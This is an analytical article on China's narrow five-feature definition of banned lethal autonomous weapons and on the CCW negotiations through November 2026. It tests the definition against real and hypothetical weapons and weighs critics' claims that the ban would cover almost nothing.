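# China's narrow definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons, and the risk of AI prohibitions that ban almost nothing

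## The arms treaty, the talks on autonomous weapons, and China's part in them

A lethal autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots". Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether to ban them, restrict them or leave them to the existing laws of war. The talks have taken place mainly under a 1980 arms treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the Convention). Governments still disagree about what counts as such a weapon, and the definition will determine which weapons a ban would cover.

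In 2018 China became the only permanent member of the UN Security Council to back a ban on autonomous weapons, but it defines the weapons it would ban by five features that a weapon must have all at once. Critics say that no real weapon has all five, which would make the ban a hollow prohibition, meaning one whose wording covers no system, or almost none, that its supporters have, are building or want. Chinese delegates and some scholars read the position differently. The dispute also matters for proposed AI red lines, which are international limits on AI behaviours or uses that must never be allowed, because a government could in principle endorse a red line on similarly narrow terms.

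### Autonomy, human control and the law of war

A weapon's autonomy depends on which tasks are left to the machine. The operator of a remotely controlled drone may still choose the target and decide to fire, whereas the operator of an autonomous weapon switches it on, and its sensors then search for anything that matches a target description stored beforehand. The operator may therefore not know which target the weapon will strike, or when and where, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), an explainer from the Turkish news outlet Anews. An autonomous weapon doesn't have to use artificial intelligence, though AI can make its behaviour harder to predict or explain.

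That uncertainty troubles lawyers. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. It obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. But to weigh the civilian harm of an attack, a commander needs some idea of where it will fall, and may not have one if the weapon selects its own target and time of attack. States disagree about whether the existing duties are enough or new rules are needed.

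Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and reported on the April 2018 talks for it. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, found that virtually every state that spoke wanted to keep human control over weapons and the use of force, but that they differed over what such control consists of. Agreeing to the general principle commits a state to little. Russia also calls human control important, but says each state should decide for itself what form it takes.

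Many proposals for new law would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian guardian of the law of war, would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the others, according to Anews (2026). The Stop Killer Robots coalition would prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. In either version, where the line falls determines how much is banned, because a weapon just outside the ban remains lawful, subject to whatever conditions the regulations impose.

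### A treaty that works by consensus

The Convention is a framework of general provisions to which states attach protocols, each prohibiting or restricting a particular kind of weapon. The five protocols cover subjects including mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. China is a party to all five.

The Convention's 128 states parties take decisions by consensus, so in practice any single country can thwart an agreement (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, calls this a de facto veto. Magnus Løvold writes for the newsletter of Lex International, a law group that campaigns for a treaty, and his reporting is the most detailed on the 2026 talks but openly partisan. The states parties adopted their most recent protocol in 2003. States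 that wanted a ban on cluster munitions gave up on the Convention and made their treaty elsewhere, in 2008.

The need for consensus affects the wording of agreements as much as the outcome of talks. A government that dislikes a proposal rarely has to reject it outright, because it can ask for a softer verb. The other governments must then accept that verb or have no agreement.

The Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group) has done most of the work on autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) of the Convention's annual meeting traces the group to a decision of the Fifth Review Conference in December 2016. It first met in November 2017. Despite its name, it is open to every interested state, and UN agencies, the Red Cross and campaign groups may attend. It cannot make law, but it makes recommendations on which the states parties decide.

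In April 2018 the group's agenda had three items: the characterization of the weapons, the relation between human and machine, and the options for dealing with the problem. The group uses "characterization" to mean a working description of which weapons the talks concern. Such a description does not itself ban anything. The states already disagreed widely about how to characterize the weapons. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian ambassador who chaired the group, identified four approaches, one of which would look at the decisions that people hand over to machines and avoid technical characteristics.

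In 2023 the states parties gave the group the more specific task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The word "instrument" is deliberately broad. It can mean a binding protocol or voluntary guidelines, so states that wanted quite different things could accept it. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, turned the task into a rolling text, a draft of possible elements that he revised as the talks went on. The group spent 30 days of formal meetings on it over those three years.

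### China's submissions, 2016 to 2025

China set out its early view for the Fifth Review Conference in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016). It wanted to define autonomous weapons first. China thought the human role in particular needed a strict definition, and that "meaningful human control" and "human judgement" were too vague. It also wanted the scope of the talks to distinguish offensive from defensive uses and lethal from non-lethal ones. China noted that most states denied that such weapons existed.

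In its 2016 paper, China raised surprisingly strong legal objections to lethal autonomous weapon systems. It doubted that the weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, held that they could not make proportionate decisions, and saw difficulty in holding anyone accountable for their use. National reviews of new weapons would not solve these problems, because the reviews differ from state to state and their findings are not binding. China therefore supported a legally binding protocol on the use of these weapons, modelled on the Convention's protocol on blinding lasers. It called on states to be cautious in using them until there was a solution. It saw some merit in the weapons for missions where nuclear, biological or chemical weapons would endanger people sent instead.

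China submitted a second position paper for the expert group's session of 9 to 13 April 2018, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists it among the working papers. In that paper, China used the five features to give the definition it had been asking for.

On the last day of that session, 13 April, the Chinese delegation went further and said it wanted to negotiate a protocol prohibiting the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the campaign asked what this covered, China replied that the ban it supported would cover use but not development or production. Wareham nonetheless counted China among the 26 states that supported the campaign's call for a ban, alongside countries such as Austria and Brazil. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected negotiations on new law at the same meeting.

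A ban on use alone is a real form of arms control, and China had already proposed one in 2016. But it is much weaker than what most people understand by "ban". A state bound by it could still design, build and stockpile the weapons, and would violate the ban only by using them.

In December 2021, China submitted a paper on military AI as a whole for the Sixth Review Conference, asking governments to keep weapon systems under human control and to refrain from seeking absolute military advantage through AI. In another paper in 2022, China proposed its own two-tier approach to autonomous weapons, under which states would prohibit an "unacceptable" class and regulate an "acceptable" one. It used the same five features as before to define the unacceptable class.

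The working paper that China (2025) addressed to the Convention's annual meeting of November 2025 contains neither a ban nor the five features. In it, China called the Convention the most appropriate forum for the subject and hoped for "substantive progress as soon as possible". It also asked for a balance between legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns, and for decisions by consensus. The omission probably means little, because the paper covers the Convention as a whole and contains more about Chinese help with clearing landmines than about autonomous weapons. The paper is also dated about two weeks after the meeting, which lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. It may therefore replace a speech that China had no chance to give.

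### The expert group's report of September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026. Tom Berendsen, the Dutch foreign minister, announced the result the next day, before the text was public. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that campaign groups were already accusing leading countries of stalling.

In den Bosch presented the report to a preparatory meeting the following week. The automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, is rough in places but clear about the report's contents. The states had agreed on a characterization of the weapons, the application of international humanitarian law, a requirement of human control and judgement and how people are to exercise it, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and responsibility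 and accountability. The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse these elements and decide, again by consensus, how to continue the work.

The parties remained far apart in the statements that followed. Austria complained that the result fell well below its expectations, since a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had been removed. It wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, and warned that another round of deliberation alone would resolve nothing. Russia saw no convincing argument for any new restriction or prohibition, and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. In a brief statement, China welcomed the report, supported the continued development of rules within the Convention, and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next step, a phrase that either camp could have endorsed.

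### The Review Conference of November 2026

Before the conference, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a slower timetable, with a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states voted for a resolution that called on the Convention's parties to move to negotiations. Nine abstained, and five voted against: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. A majority that size is enough to pass a resolution in the General Assembly, but not to make a decision under the Convention.

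The Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia began by blocking the agenda. A clear majority backed Schialer's approach early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives an almost hour-by-hour account of what happened to it afterwards.

| When | The mandate under discussion |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
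| Thursday 19 November, evening | The same proposal with its operative parts in square brackets, the mark for words in dispute; "consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law, and add further rules "where appropriate" |
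| Friday night | Various compromises, ending with an instrument containing "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday 21 November, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The conference adopted the last version. The expert group now has until 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. A binding protocol is one possibility. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and insisted that binding law was still possible, but the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

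Russia did most to weaken the mandate. It reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and a rumor among delegates was that its head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames only Russia for blocking formal negotiations. But Løvold also blames the United States, and the activists in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) accused both countries of blocking stronger language.

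The Guardian's account, which Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster, relayed in *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, is more favorable to the Americans. Washington hesitated over a binding protocol, but diplomats told the newspaper that the American delegates had tried to find consensus, while Russia had obstructed the talks deliberately and in bad faith. The account lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. It is less clear about Europe, because it includes European states in that group but also names Britain, France and Germany among the powers that preferred a non-binding agreement.

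Judging by the available reporting, China did not block the mandate. The conference did not settle what a prohibition would cover. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, told reporters that the next two years would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under international humanitarian law and which they can only regulate.

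## What China's five criteria cover when applied to real weapons

In April 2018, China listed five features of the autonomous weapons it would prohibit. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats them with slightly different wording.

### The wording in 2018 and 2022

A few days after the Chinese delegation called for a ban, Kania quoted most of the 2018 wording in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), but she left out the definition of lethality. *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) includes the definition, and a forum post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, reproduces that passage.

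| Feature | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough payload for the weapon to be lethal | "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means" |
| Autonomy | "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task" | Same words |
| Impossibility of termination | Once started, "there is no way to terminate the device" | Once started, "there is no way to terminate the operation" |
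| Indiscriminate effect (2018) or killing (2022) | The device kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" | Same words, apart from "mission" for "task" |
| Evolution | The device learns by itself from its environment and expands its functions "in a way exceeding human expectations" | The same, but "in a degree exceeding human expectations" |

Two of the changes could matter to a lawyer. In 2018, the termination feature depended on whether anyone could terminate the device, so a weapon that its crew could recall but not switch off might have met it. The same weapon would not meet the 2022 version, because recalling it ends the operation. China also replaced "effect" with "killing", moving away from the Convention's full title, which refers to weapons with indiscriminate effects. But it would be unwise to rely heavily on either change, because the version China (2022)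 circulated that July was labelled "Unofficial Translation", and some of the differences may be the translator's.

Between 2018 and 2022, China changed the purpose of its list of features more than the wording. In 2018 it used the features to define lethal autonomous weapons as a whole, so a weapon that lacked any one of them fell outside the talks. In 2022 it used them only to define its "unacceptable" class. It described the wider subject loosely, as autonomous platforms with a lethal payload, and added that its two classes would not hamper further discussion of the definition. A ship's gun that fires by itself while a sailor supervises it was therefore outside the talks on China's 2018 terms. The 2022 terms brought it into the talks as a candidate for regulation, but they did not widen the ban.

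Because China had separated the two questions, it could later join the consensus on the expert group's 2026 characterization without giving up its narrow ban. That characterization omits the last three of China's five criteria. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) describes it as concerning weapons capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without a human operator intervening.

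### All five features at once

Paragraph 11 of China's 2022 paper lists five characteristics of unacceptable autonomous weapons. In paragraph 12, China suggests that states work towards a legal instrument, modelled on the Convention's protocol on blinding lasers, to prohibit weapons "with all of the five characteristics". A weapon with only four of them would therefore not be banned.

China confirmed this reading at the expert group's July 2022 session, after Canada worried that the emphasis on lethality could open the door to non-lethal autonomous weapons. Acheson (2022), in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, reported China's reply that nobody could single out one of the five features because they had to be taken together, so it saw no problem with including lethality. This doesn't answer Canada's objection, because if a weapon must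 have all five features, a non-lethal weapon with the other four escapes the ban.

China does not seem to have changed its position since. Gerald Mako's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026) found the cumulative threshold unchanged in China's contributions through the 2025 sessions. In an October 2025 statement published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and wanted consensus first on the characterization and the scope of regulation.

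Paragraph 11 complicates matters because China wrote that the basic characteristics of unacceptable weapons should "include but not limited to" the five. In many texts, as in contracts, this phrase signals breadth. The US Department of Defense, for example, adds to its definition of an autonomous weapon that this "includes, but is not limited to" weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The phrase there introduces one example of a covered weapon and leaves room for others.

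In China's paper, the phrase "including but not limited to" introduces a list of conditions. If a weapon must have every characteristic on the list to count as unacceptable, each addition shrinks the class of unacceptable weapons. A sixth characteristic would give a state one more way to show that its weapon falls outside that class.

The cumulative reading, that China would prohibit only weapons with all five features, has much better support than the more generous alternative. China wrote that states could prohibit weapons with all five, but not that they could prohibit only those. The five might therefore describe the clearest case of an unacceptable weapon, and states could add others on other grounds. But this reading fits badly with China's answer to Canada and with paragraph 9, where China warned that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence. China did leave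 itself some room by encouraging "more specific evaluation criteria" for autonomy and evolution, which could make those two features easier or harder to meet.

### Testing the definition on weapons

A coverage test checks a proposed ban against a list of real and foreseeable weapons to see which it would catch. Five of the weapons below exist and have some claim to autonomy:

- The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area searching for a target and then strikes it by crashing into it. It searches for radar signals, and the people who launch it need not know which radar it will hit.
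- The Phalanx is an American naval gun that detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles, under the eye of a crew.
- An encapsulated torpedo mine, such as the American CAPTOR of the Cold War, lies in wait underwater, listens for a submarine and releases a torpedo at it.
- The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge. The UN's Panel of Experts on Libya reported in 2021 that such weapons had been programmed there to attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, has maintained that an operator decides on the strike.
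- A drone with autonomous terminal guidance, of the kind flown in Ukraine in 2025, has a pilot who picks the target. Software then steers the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link.

The table also includes an anti-personnel landmine because, as Lundgren and Wood point out, landmines count as autonomous weapons under the definition common among states and campaigners. The last two rows describe an imaginary swarm of armed drones that keeps learning in the field and that nobody can recall. The swarm has a list of permitted targets in the first of these rows and no list in the second.

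"Disputed" means that there are conflicting accounts of the weapon or that the answer depends on a word China has not defined. Many of the disputes are old. The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) records that delegations discussed close-in guns like the Phalanx, and whether the talks should cover weapons that have a manual override or can destroy or deactivate themselves. Manufacturers seldom publish full details of how their weapons can be stopped, which adds to the uncertainty.

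| Weapon | Lethality | Autonomy | No termination | Indiscriminate killing | Evolution | Source for the main judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Not met | Not met | Lundgren and Wood, on anti-radiation weapons |
| Phalanx | Disputed | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Wyatt, discussed below |
| Encapsulated torpedo mine | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Not met | Not met | United Nations, on self-deactivation |
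| Kargu-2 | Met | Disputed | Disputed | Not met | Not met | UN Panel of Experts on Libya; STM |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Met | Not met | Disputed | Not met | Not met | China's wording, applied to the type |
| Anti-personnel landmine | Met | Disputed | Disputed | Met | Not met | Lundgren and Wood, on landmines |
| Learning swarm with a target list | Met | Met | Met | Not met | Met | Hypothetical |
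| Learning swarm without a target list | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Hypothetical |

Only the last weapon in the table falls under the ban. Even if every "disputed" entry became "met", all six existing weapons would still fall outside it, because none of them has the evolution feature and only the landmine kills regardless of target.

How a weapon is marked for lethality depends on whether one looks at its warhead or its target. In *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, Wyatt reads the criterion as excluding weapons whose main purpose is to destroy vehicles or munitions, which would leave out the Harpy, the Phalanx and the torpedo mine. But China's definition concerns the payload, and a charge that wrecks a radar station will also kill the people working in it. Still, China did ask the expert group to distinguish weapons against equipment from weapons against people, so it may have intended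 the same exclusion.

The answers are clearer for indiscriminate killing. A Harpy cannot detect whether a family lives next to the radar, so an attack with one could well be indiscriminate under the law of war if the commander had no good grounds for believing the area was clear. But the weapon targets only radars, so it doesn't kill "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". China's criterion describes a weapon with no selectivity at all, while an attack can be unlawfully indiscriminate even if the weapon is selective.

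No existing weapon in the table is known to meet the evolution feature. Image-recognition software in a drone learns from examples before deployment, which is different from acquiring new functions during a mission. Lundgren and Wood think a weapon able to learn in real time and alter its own program almost certainly could not go through the testing that armed forces must complete before fielding it. Wyatt considered such a weapon beyond current technology and doubted that states would want one.

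That part of his judgement may become outdated. A reader commenting on the forum post points to AI agents that keep an external memory or learn a new task from a few examples. Such an agent could change its behaviour in the field while its underlying model stayed exactly as the testers approved it. It is unclear whether China would call this evolution. The text also does not specify whose expectations the weapon must exceed. A manufacturer that warned its customers to expect new behaviour could argue that whatever the weapon later learned was within human expectations.

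### Removing one feature at a time

Suppose that China gave up one of its conditions and kept the other four. It would make less difference than one might think.

Removing the lethality criterion would not bring any existing weapon in the table under the ban. It would ban a learning swarm that fired non-lethal ammunition, provided that indiscriminate "killing" was also changed to indiscriminate use of force. Canada was worried about roughly this case.

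If the autonomy criterion were dropped, the ban would also cover a swarm whose operators approved the first strike and then lost any way to stop the attacks that followed. This change would not add any existing weapon to the ban either.

Removing the termination feature from the definition might not widen the ban, because a weapon with a working off switch may also lack the autonomy feature, which requires that there be no human control from start to finish. A learning swarm with a recall signal, for example, might still fall outside the ban, since a recall signal is arguably a form of human control.

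If China dropped the criterion of indiscriminate killing, its definition would also cover the swarm with a target list. This would be a real improvement, since a military is far more likely to want a swarm that attacks enemy vehicles than one that attacks everything. The definition would still not cover any existing weapon.

Evolution is the only criterion whose removal might extend China's definition to an existing weapon, the landmine. Once laid, an old-fashioned anti-personnel mine kills or maims whoever steps on it without human involvement, and no one can stop it from a distance. It comes closer to China's description than any of the modern weapons in the table. China would probably answer that a mine is automatic and not autonomous, a distinction it asked the expert group to draw. Even if mines were excluded for that reason, the definition without evolution would also cover a crude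 drone that attacked any person its camera detected and had no recall link, because such a drone would not have to learn anything.

China's ban could cover the Harpy, the torpedo mine and the Kargu-2 only if China dropped both indiscriminate killing and evolution from its criteria. The ban would then apply to lethal weapons that act without human control and that nobody can stop, which could include all three if the disputed entries were judged to meet the remaining criteria. The Phalanx and the drone with terminal guidance would remain lawful, because a crew supervises the Phalanx and a pilot chooses the drone's target. A ban based on only the first three criteria would therefore be substantial but still allow much of what armies use.

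If China also gave up the termination feature, its definition would resemble the 2026 characterization, whose scope is itself disputed. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the group's final session, delegates argue over a sentence that would exclude certain weapons whose operator has already determined the target or group of targets. Ireland's delegate feared a loophole, arguing that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels. This concern is especially relevant to a Harpy that circles for hours or a mine that waits for months.

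### "Entire process" and "no way to terminate"

Most real weapons have some human involvement, and most designers include some way to stop them. Either one is enough to exempt a weapon from China's ban, because China wrote the autonomy and termination criteria in absolute terms. Kania noted that under the 2018 text, even limited human involvement would exempt a weapon, as would a failsafe that shut it down after a malfunction.

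Whether a weapon has the autonomy feature depends on the meaning of "task", which Wyatt found vague. The word could refer to a single decision to use force, the acquisition of a target, or an entire mission. Suppose a crew programs and launches a Harpy, which destroys a radar two hours later. If the task is finding and striking the radar, no human took part and the weapon has the feature. If the task is the whole mission, the weapon lacks the feature, because the crew programmed it and chose when to launch it, so human intervention was not absent from the "entire process". Someone has to decide to use any weapon, so under the broadest meaning of "task" no real weapon would have the feature.

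The termination feature has the same weakness. A weapon does not meet this criterion if there is any way to terminate it, however poor. A drone might have a recall link that the enemy is certain to jam, or an abort button that works only in the first ten seconds of flight. China's wording does not require the means of stopping the weapon to be reliable, or the operator to have time to use it. According to the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), several other states stressed that "nominal human input" was not sufficient, meaning input that made no material difference to how the weapon selected or engaged its target. China's list of five features contains no such safeguard, though its conditions for acceptable weapons are stricter.

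Wyatt used the Phalanx to illustrate the exclusion. The gun can operate autonomously, but it falls outside the definition because a human overseer can override it. That seems sensible, since few supporters of a ban have in mind a gun that defends a ship against missiles, and a crew that can stop it is a real protection. But the same wording also excludes weapons whose override is useless.

Wyatt also thought it highly unlikely that a state would deploy a weapon it could not deactivate or take control of. If he is right, armed forces already have their own reasons to avoid weapons that meet the termination criterion, and they would give up little under a ban. However, militaries do use mines and fire-and-forget munitions, so they evidently accept that they cannot always call a weapon back. They accept this when the weapon looks for a narrow type of target, but no commander is likely to want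 a weapon that cannot be called back and also kills indiscriminately.

### A feature that existing law already covers

International humanitarian law already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a military target. Any weapon that killed "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" would therefore be unlawful today, whether or not it was autonomous or could learn. As Wyatt observed, this makes indiscriminate killing an odd requirement for a new ban. Because China would ban only weapons that kill this way, its ban would cover only weapons that no state may lawfully use anyway.

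A ban can still be worth having when it overlaps with older law. The general rule leaves each state to judge its own weapons, and states that never agree on how to apply it might agree to ban a named class of weapons. A treaty could also go further than the general rule by prohibiting states from developing, producing or selling the weapons.

The ban that China proposed, as Wareham reported it in 2018, covered only use. China's 2022 paper referred more broadly to prohibiting the weapons, but the model it named, the blinding laser protocol, forbids only use and transfer, not development or production. A ban on using weapons that are already unlawful to use adds little beyond clarity and perhaps some stigma.

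Because of the overlap, a state that conceded that one of its weapons fell under China's ban would be conceding that the weapon killed without regard to target, which amounts to admitting that it had built an illegal weapon. A state accused of breaching the ban would therefore dispute that feature first, and the weapon's target list would be the obvious evidence. Delegates noted in 2018 that self-learning could enable a machine to redefine its targets, so a learning weapon might depart from its list, but an outsider could hardly prove that before it happened.

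### Weapons that fit neither class

Under the two-tier approach in China's 2022 paper, a weapon can be neither unacceptable nor acceptable, because paragraph 13 sets separate conditions for the acceptable class. An acceptable weapon may have a high degree of autonomy, but it must always be under human control. People must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with the basic principles of the law of war, including distinction and proportionality.

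Many weapons that escape the ban would fail China's conditions for acceptable weapons. A Harpy without a recall link is not unacceptable, because it looks for a particular kind of target and does not learn. But it isn't acceptable either, because people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. The same is true of the landmine and of a torpedo mine that its owner cannot switch off remotely. The Phalanx passes, since its crew can stop it, and the drone with terminal guidance passes only if the pilot can still abort during the final approach.

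The learning swarm with a target list also plainly fails the conditions for an acceptable weapon, but is not among the weapons to be prohibited under paragraph 12. It has four of the five features, including the two that most people would find alarming: it changes in ways its makers did not expect, and no one can stop it.

One way to close the gap is for states to treat every weapon that fails the acceptable conditions as unacceptable. This would ban any weapon that people cannot suspend at any time, including the swarm, the landmine and probably the Harpy. Paragraph 10 of China's paper offers some support for this reading, since it refers to classifying autonomous weapons into two categories, which suggests there is no third. A diplomat could cite that paragraph to hold China to the stronger half of its paper.

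States could instead treat every weapon that lacks at least one of the five features as acceptable, and turn the conditions in paragraph 13 into duties about how to build and use it. The Lieber Institute article takes roughly this view, accepting autonomy in any such weapon as long as human involvement is "appropriate". This reading fits better with what China told Canada and with China's stated dislike of general prohibitions. Under it, the swarm's owner would have a duty to add a way to suspend the swarm.

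That duty may not be firm. In paragraph 14 China supports tiered regulation of acceptable weapons, but lets each country decide which measures to adopt and how to implement them, "based on their own national situation". The country that owns the swarm would therefore judge for itself whether the means of suspending it was good enough.

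## The view that the ban was drafted to cover nothing

China would give up little under its ban, because the ban covers none of the existing weapons in the coverage test. Some critics suspect that China drafted it this way on purpose, so that it could take credit for backing a ban while its armed forces went on developing autonomous weapons. The wording of the ban cannot prove that motive.

### Kania's case for strategic ambiguity

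Elsa Kania, who studied the Chinese military at the Center for a New American Security, a research group, published her critique four days after the Chinese delegation called for a ban. She saw "a degree of strategic ambiguity" in China's diplomacy and a preference for keeping its options open.

China's position was ambiguous partly because of the order of its statements. In 2016 China supported a binding protocol. In its position paper of April 2018, it did not repeat that support and asked only for full consideration of how general legal norms apply to the weapons. It also opposed any "prejudged outcome which may impede the development of AI technology". Within days, its delegation asked to negotiate a ban. Governments that wanted a treaty and governments that did not could therefore both quote China.

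Kania objected mainly to the definition. She argued that a ban on weapons with the five features could be symbolic, and that it would implicitly legitimize autonomous weapons without them. If she is right, China's treaty could be worse than no treaty. A state that fields an autonomous weapon today has to defend it under the general law of war. Under China's treaty, it could also argue that governments had considered which autonomous weapons to forbid and left this one out.

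Kania also pointed out that on 13 April, the day of the ban statement, the Chinese air force released details of a coming contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The contest would measure progress in the technology and explore new ideas for fighting with swarms. She thought the two announcements showed that China's diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop it from building such weapons.

She was probably right about that, but the announcements don't contradict each other. The ban the delegation described covered use but not development. A swarm can also fly without pilots and still attack only certain targets, obey a recall signal and not learn during its mission. The shared date is even weaker evidence of deception. A government running a careful deception would be unlikely to advertise a swarm contest on the day it called for a ban, so the timing suggests, if anything, that the air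 force and the diplomats had not coordinated their announcements.

Kania's evidence from a military dictionary is more damaging. In 2011, seven years before China's diplomats wrote their definition, the Chinese military defined an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Kania noted how much stricter the diplomats' definition was. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two texts define different terms, and an army may want a broader term for planning than a diplomat wants for a ban. Still, a weapon that distinguishes enemy targets does not kill "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets", as China's fourth criterion requires. Any weapon that meets the military's definition and works as intended therefore falls outside the ban.

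Kania linked the ban to what Chinese strategists call legal warfare, in which a military uses international law to strengthen its own legal position and restrict its adversary. She suggested that China might want to pressure the United States and other democracies, where public opinion has more influence on the armed forces, while keeping its own freedom to develop the weapons. She saw a partial precedent in China's conduct on cyber issues. Beijing had denounced American "cyber hegemonism" while building offensive cyber forces, and its reported rejection of a final report in 2017 contributed to the collapse of a UN expert group on information security.

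One problem with this explanation is that a ban covering no real weapon would leave the United States as free as China, so it cannot restrict an adversary through law. China could gain only from announcing its support for a ban. It did gain something, because the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted it among the supporters of a ban and the United States among the opponents.

Kania hedged her conclusions. She wrote that China "might be" ambiguous for these reasons, and that its motives deserved more study. She acknowledged research by the political scientist Iain Johnston showing that China had accepted some arms control treaties that constrained it. She also thought the Chinese military was unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons on a battlefield. Its commanders prize centralized control and hesitate to give discretion to their own subordinates, let alone to machines.

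If Chinese commanders do not want weapons they cannot control, China gives up nothing by renouncing them, as the critics say. But a government that genuinely feared losing control of its weapons would also choose to ban uncontrollable ones.

### Ambiguity about scope and about timing

Ray Acheson described China's five features as a package in a report on the July 2022 session for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Acheson did not call the ban empty, and criticized Russia far more sharply for refusing any new rules. The report matters to the critics mainly because it records China's answer to Canada. After that answer, it is hard to argue that China misunderstood how its own list worked.

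Acheson's report also shows how a proposed ban that covers nothing can have effects before anyone adopts it. Stop Killer Robots told the same session that many states now recognized the need to prohibit certain autonomous weapons. It treated this as common ground, but admitted "important differences" in how states formulated their prohibitions. Counted this way, China's proposal adds to the apparent agreement even if it would prohibit nothing.

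Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations made a different complaint in November 2026. She told the news agency AFP that China had maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity" (The Straits Times, *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*). Her reason was that China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions have matured (AFP's Spanish report in Excélsior, *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*).

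Her complaint is therefore about when China would accept a treaty, whereas Kania's was about what the treaty would cover. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs is waiting partly for consensus on the characterization and the scope of regulation, but China is one of the parties that must agree. It can delay the moment when conditions are mature by withholding its agreement, and it has set no date by which it expects to agree.

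### China's votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has taken up a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and China has abstained each time. The first three votes were in the full Assembly. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) lists the votes for the first year, Human Rights Watch (2024) for the second, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* for the third. The Straits Times reported the October 2026 vote, which took place in the Assembly's disarmament committee, where resolutions are considered before they reach the full Assembly.

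| Vote | What the resolution asked for | For | Against | Abstaining | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 152 | 4 | 11 | Abstained |
| December 2024 | Two days of informal consultations in New York | 166 | 3 | 15 | Abstained |
| December 2025 | Completion of the expert group's elements, "with a view to future negotiations" | 164 | 6 | 7 | Abstained |
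| October 2026 | A move to negotiations under the Convention | 163 | 5 | 9 | Abstained |

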